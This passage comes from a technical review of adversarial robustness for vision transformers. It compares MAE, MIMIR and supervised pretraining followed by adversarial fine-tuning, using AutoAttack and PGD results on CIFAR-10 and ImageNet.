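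In those experiments, attacking the images during pretraining helped more than the penalty did. A tiny vision transformer on CIFAR-10 reached 42.3% accuracy under PGD after ordinary MAE pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 46.3% when pretraining used attacked images, and to 47.6% when it also used the penalty. With λ ten times smaller, the penalty's benefit disappeared (46.2%), and with λ a hundred times larger, accuracy fell to 43.2%. On ImageNet, with two-step attacks in fine-tuning, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16%.

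MIMIR gives almost no protection without adversarial fine-tuning. After five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, its ViT-S had 0.20% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.02% for MAE. After 50 epochs, the figures were 0.18% and 0.05%. Adversarial pretraining can provide a better starting point for a robust classifier, but the model still needs adversarial fine-tuning.

The final classifier is an ordinary fixed network, with no noise or prompt at test time, so standard AutoAttack is a suitable test. Xu and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for MIMIR, one that raises the mutual information and one that pushes the features apart. Neither was much stronger than ordinary PGD. The ImageNet results of these tests are doubtful, because they list 54.6% accuracy under PGD for ViT-S, while another part of the paper gives 42.4% for a model with apparently the same training. The tests may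 have used a weaker attack. To argue that gradient masking is absent, the researchers plot how the loss changes with the weights, but gradient masking concerns how the loss changes with the image.

Longer pretraining made MIMIR more robust when fine-tuning was held at 50 epochs. Wu and colleagues certified more images after 1,100 epochs of pretraining than after 700 in most settings. These results don't show extra epochs making a pixel-trained network more fragile, which might happen under the frequency explanation because the network learns finer detail. But both methods corrupt the input and fine-tune for robustness, so an ordinary MAE could behave differently.

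### Does the starting point matter after adversarial training?

Two studies each compared different starting points under its own fixed adversarial fine-tuning recipe. *Beyond Pretrained Features* fine-tuned a ViT-B for 20 epochs with five-step attacks, while Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-S for 100 epochs with one-step attacks. Both measured AutoAttack accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation size of 4/255.

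| Network and fine-tuning | Starting point | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 20 epochs | Random weights | 56.97 | 19.50 |
| ViT-B, 20 epochs | MAE | 69.67 | 34.56 |
| ViT-B, 20 epochs | Noise-trained MAE | 69.28 | 34.84 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs | Random weights | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs | Supervised | 67.04 | 33.70 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs | MAE | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs | MIMIR | 71.02 | 37.22 |

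MAE does better than supervised pretraining after adversarial training, but worse after ordinary fine-tuning. Its 1.9-point lead is about twice the standard error, so the direction is likely but not certain. A model's robustness after ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not reliably predict its value as a starting point for adversarial training. The reason may be that adversarial training removes fragile features regardless of their source and keeps the useful features from pretraining.

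Pretraining on noise has no measurable benefit in this setting, since the 0.28-point difference is well within sampling error. The noise-trained MAE with its denoising defence reaches 33.70%, about level with the adversarially trained versions. The researchers point out that longer and more careful adversarial training does better than either.

MAE's advantage over random weights is 15.1 points in the ViT-B experiment and 4.2 in the ViT-S one. The networks and attacks are not the same, but the longer fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference, because a network that starts from random weights has learned very little after 20 epochs.

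Neither comparison includes BEiT or any other network trained to predict tokens, so it is an open question whether the reconstruction target still matters after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier results in which SimMIM pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of images, gave about the same robustness as training from scratch, and CLIP pretraining lowered robustness in some set-ups.

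A broader study favours labels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 40 pretrained networks, with between 5 and 90 million parameters, that the researchers fine-tuned adversarially on six datasets with limited training data. They compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, whose loss is

CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image x. The second penalises any difference between the class probabilities for x and its attacked copy x′, and β sets the balance between accuracy and stability. In tests with AutoAttack under three distance measures and with ordinary image corruptions, TRADES did better overall, especially with large networks.

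Supervised pretraining gave the best results after 50 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network. When the researchers fine-tuned for only five epochs, or trained only the final classifier, networks already adversarially trained on labelled ImageNet images did best. MIMIR fits the second finding, since it needed only 5 or 10 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning to come close to the result it reached after 100.

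The 40 networks weren't matched in architecture or data, which may explain why the first finding seems to conflict with MAE's lead over supervised pretraining on ImageNet. Of the 35 without adversarial pretraining, 26 learned only from labels, some of them on a larger version of ImageNet, while four learned from images alone, with methods such as MAE and DINO. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets were often the best. The ranking therefore reflects data and architecture as well as the pretraining objective. Labels from pretraining are also more likely to help when the downstream dataset is small.

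### What makes the strongest models robust?

MIMIR's results allow a rough comparison of the pretraining objective with other choices. Each row below changes one thing and starts from the previous row's result.

| Change | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining to MAE, ViT-S | 33.70 → 35.64 | 1.9 |
| MAE to MIMIR | 35.64 → 37.22 | 1.6 |
| One-step PGD to a stronger two-step attack in fine-tuning | 37.22 → 42.86 | 5.6 |
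| 100 to 300 epochs of fine-tuning | 42.86 → 46.10 | 3.2 |
| ViT-S to ViT-B | 46.10 → 54.28 | 8.2 |

The gains depend on the order in which the changes are made, but the fine-tuning recipe and network size clearly matter more here than the choice between these objectives. The stronger attack in fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but the longer schedule then recovered that loss.

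With plain vision transformers, MIMIR does better than earlier models. Its ViT-B has 76.3% clean accuracy and 54.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.1% and 50.3% for a ViT-B that started from standard pretraining and had the same number of epochs and attack steps. MIMIR pretrains on ImageNet-1k, so more data doesn't explain its lead. AdvXL, which pretrains and fine-tunes on much larger datasets, reached 53.0% with a ViT-B under 20-step PGD, though with only 20 epochs of fine-tuning. PGD is usually a weaker test than AutoAttack.

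The advantage nearly disappears in other architectures. Swin-L, a large Swin transformer, reaches 59.7% under AutoAttack with MIMIR, against 59.6% in earlier work by Liu and colleagues. The smaller Swin-B reaches 55.9% with MIMIR and 56.2% without it. MIMIR needed only 100 epochs of fine-tuning for Swin-L and 150 for Swin-B, compared with 300 for the earlier models. Xu and colleagues call their results state of the art under the RobustBench procedure, but new models keep joining that leaderboard, so their comparison doesn't show which transformer is the most robust in 2026.
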